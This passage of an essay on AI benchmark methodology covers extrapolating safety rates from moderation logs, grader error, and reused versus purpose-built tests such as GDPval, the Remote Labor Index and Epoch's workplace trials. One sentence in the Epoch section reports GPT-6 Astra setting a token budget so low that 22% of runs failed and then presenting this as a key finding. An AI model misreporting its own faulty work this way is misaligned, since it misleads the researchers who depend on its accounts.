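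The result depends heavily on the grader's error rates, which are also estimates. If the grader catches only half of the unsafe replies, the corrected rate rises to 3.0%. The rate of wrong flags matters even more. If staff estimated the 0.5% from one mistake in 200 safe replies, the real rate could be nearly 3%. A rate of 2% would explain all 20 flags even if none of the replies were unsafe.

The argument fails at extrapolation to ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles those in the log, a million conversations would include 1,000 of this kind. Counting one reply for each, a rate of 2.2% gives about 22 unsafe replies, well under the limit of 50.

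But the company has not tested the other 999,000 conversations. If the model gives an unsafe reply in one of every 10,000, these conversations would add about 100 unsafe replies, for a total of about 122. If the rate is one in 100,000, they would add about 10, for a total of about 32. The new model could therefore meet the limit or exceed it by a wide margin, depending on a rate that nobody has measured. At the higher rate, more than four-fifths of the harm would come from conversations unlike any in the test.

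The company should test ordinary conversations, since more flagged ones wouldn't help. The total stays under the limit only if ordinary conversations add no more than about 28 unsafe replies per million. If the grader also catches 70% of unsafe replies in these conversations, the company would need to test roughly 150,000 replies without one confirmed unsafe case to be 95% confident that they meet this condition. Staff would have to read about 750 false alarms. The calculation still treats the figure of 22 as exact and assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one.

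The decision needs a separate justification, because the limit doesn't account for how severe each unsafe reply is or for the alternative to releasing the new model. If the current model gives 300 unsafe replies per million and the new one gives 122 of similar severity, the new model would still fail the test, and the company would keep the worse model in service.

### The weakest inference for each kind of material

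Which inference is weakest depends on both the claim and the material. The table's entries apply to the broad claims people often make from these scores.

| Material | Claim | Weakest inference | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The model can fix bugs | Scoring | The tests pass some wrong patches and fail some right ones |
| Professional exams | The model is ready for professional work | Extrapolation | The questions supply facts and answer options that a professional would have to find |
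| Moderation records | The model is safe in ordinary use | Extrapolation | Most of the harm occurs in conversations that nobody flagged |
| Preference data | The model is aligned | Scoring | People chose replies that pleased them, even when those replies were wrong or unsafe |

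## Is it better to repair reused material or to build a new test?

After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. It reasoned that issues, code and tests from open-source projects come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so they don't always fit together as a self-contained task. Sühr and colleagues make a similar proposal for personality tests and exams.

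There is also a good case for reusing material. People who write a test decide in advance what will be difficult, and they can miss problems that never occurred to them. The user who reported the badly formatted heading in Sphinx was not choosing problems for a test. Reuse also takes little effort, and some of the material comes with results from thousands of people.

The choice is less stark than it sounds, because the best-known purpose-built tests also start from work that somebody had already done.

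### Three tests built from professional work

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 office work tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, basing them on things they had produced at work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task has a request, usually with files to read, and an expert's finished version of the work. In an example from Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

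For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human version without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human version 47.6% of the time. That was in 2025, and current models would probably score much higher.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI mostly bought finished projects from freelancers, such as animations, floor plans and web games. They paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The 240 projects in the final set had originally cost $633 and taken 29 hours each, on average. Three people compare the model's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether the model's is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

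The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result therefore rose from six projects to about 99 in 13 months. Some of this increase came from better agent software, because the Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models a stronger setup than earlier ones had.

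Epoch AI staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch marked the results against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs, so Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models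 it was studying.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The trial may have detected a difference that benchmarks miss. But with only about a dozen tasks, one very bad result could lower a model's average by several points.

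### Expert graders make mistakes too

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the people who compared chatbot replies for *RMB*. Other experts then looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of their ratings they judged the model's version better.

The comparisons weren't fully blind either, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the results. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. An employer would care about those squares, so sensitivity to presentation isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the model's calculations are correct.

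The Remote Labor Index has a much higher agreement rate, 94.4%, but this is weak evidence that its graders are reliable. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95% of the time, because nearly everything fails. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random evaluators would agree only 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again on today's models would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

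Their evaluators also took only 11 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice a corrupted file or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and many early failures were this obvious. It may not be long enough to find a wrong measurement in a set of building plans. False accepts could become more common as models stop making crude errors, and they may account for some of the recent rise.

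Slower grading is expensive. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, and its main results used nine comparisons per task. For 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends using people.

### The choice of tasks

Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and ruled out 21. They excluded projects that involve talking to the client, as well as back-end programming, which evaluators couldn't easily check in a web browser. SWE-bench includes only changes that came with tests, so its grading method also limited which work it could cover.

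For GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations with high total pay in the largest sectors of the American economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake, arguing that anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will matter most. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design and cybersecurity but not government or real estate. An economist studying jobs would reasonably prefer OpenAI's selection. Both selections reflect what the designers expected to be important, which is the problem reuse is supposed to avoid.

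The samples are also small. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to place Fable 5.2 well ahead of the models at 21%, but not to separate models at 41% and 45%.

Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing it makes sense if the goal is to find what models still can't do, but it also lowers scores. If the leading models had scored 100% on that task, including it would have raised their average from 65% to about 68%. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks models have mastered, progress between rounds will look slower than it is.

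Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but also hides its faults. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so outsiders can't check those projects for errors. An independent auditor could find the SWE-Bench Pro task that requires a wrong answer only because that task was public. When Epoch reviewed other organisations' benchmarks in October, it judged one sound and three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on four others because it lacked information.

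OpenAI recommends GDPval as an example of privately written tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. But the published scores come from 220 tasks whose prompts and files OpenAI has released, so outsiders can inspect them but models can also be trained on them. One compromise would be to keep the tasks private and let an auditor with no stake in the results read all of them.

### One attempt and no feedback

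GDPval's requests are more complete than most instructions at work. To test the effect, OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled to work out what it was supposed to do. An expert who writes a careful, complete request can therefore make the same mistake as an examiner who puts all of a patient's relevant symptoms in one paragraph.

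At work, someone usually comments on a first draft. None of the three tests includes this, so they may underrate a model that could fix its mistakes after one remark. They also leave out the cost of checking. GDPval's experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the human version 39% of the time. If an expert reviews its work and redoes the whole task whenever it isn't better than the human version, the expected time is:

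4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 is about 90 times faster than the expert, but in this scenario it reduces the time needed by only 11%. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that the scenario is too harsh, because a real user would adjust the request and try again.

Some evaluators have begun to include human help in their tests. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave a model two rounds of comments on one task. Upwork has tested agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had completed to their clients' satisfaction. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes the cost of the human help agents needed to finish as more useful than the completion rate. A company that plans to have staff supervise a model needs that figure more than a score for unaided work.

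### What repair can fix

Purpose-built tests therefore have many of the same problems as reused material, and they cost more than repairing it. However, each of the main repair methods has left some problems unfixed.

| Repair | Example | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Three developers checked each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks | 82 of the 500 tasks in Verified still had faults |
| Stronger tests | SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of patches that had passed | 53 of its 500 test suites first required details of one solution |
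| Rewritten questions | SWE-Bench Pro added a list of requirements to each issue | About 30% of the public tasks were still broken |
| Fresh items | SWE-rebench tested models on 57 new pull requests | The sample was too small to rank the leaders |

Models have made faults much easier to find. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers carried out 1,430 separate reviews, and AI agents working with a researcher found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative but caught the same broad kinds of fault. Benchmark makers now have little excuse not to run a check like this before release.

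Finding a fault is easier than correcting it. Deleting broken tasks is easy, but the remaining ones are probably neater than real work. To correct a task, someone has to decide what the right behaviour is, and the original material often doesn't include that. A pull request contains the fix that the maintainers merged, but not the other fixes they would have accepted. A moderation log has no entries for harm that nobody flagged, and a preference pair has no label for whether either reply was good enough.

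Evaluators can collect the missing information, as METR did when it asked maintainers to judge models' patches. This means building a new grader for old tasks, as the Remote Labor Index also did with freelancers' projects. For tests of capability, I expect this combination to work better in most cases than reusing both the tasks and the grader or building both from scratch, because the tasks come from people who needed the work done and the grader is designed for the new claim.

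### When to repair and when to build

A developer comparing this week's version of a coding model with last week's needs a quick, cheap test. A repaired benchmark with some fresh tasks is good enough, since most grading errors will affect both versions similarly and a wrong choice is easy to reverse.

A company that wants to let a model work without review should build at least a small test from its own tasks. Epoch's 11 tasks can't measure how well models do office work in general, but they are useful for Epoch's decisions. Epoch now partly automates chart-making, the task that models had mastered.

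Detecting rare harms requires reused material, because a few hundred expert-written tasks will probably miss them. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 240 tasks has only about a 2% chance of catching it. Conversation logs can supply hundreds of thousands of cases, provided the sample includes conversations that nobody flagged. Exams are also better for comparing a model with a whole profession, as long as the claim is about exam performance, because they come with results from thousands of candidates. GDPval has only one expert's version of each task.

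The choice also depends on how long the test will stay useful. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks more than tripled in eight months, and the Remote Labor Index may not stay difficult for much longer. Thousands of hours of expert work are hard to justify for a test that will be useful for a year, unless it informs an important enough decision. Where new material keeps arriving, as with bug reports or annual exams, replacing the questions regularly is usually a better use of effort. Repairing a test is a poor use of effort once its answers are widely available or the best models pass nearly everything, and both are now true of SWE-bench Verified.
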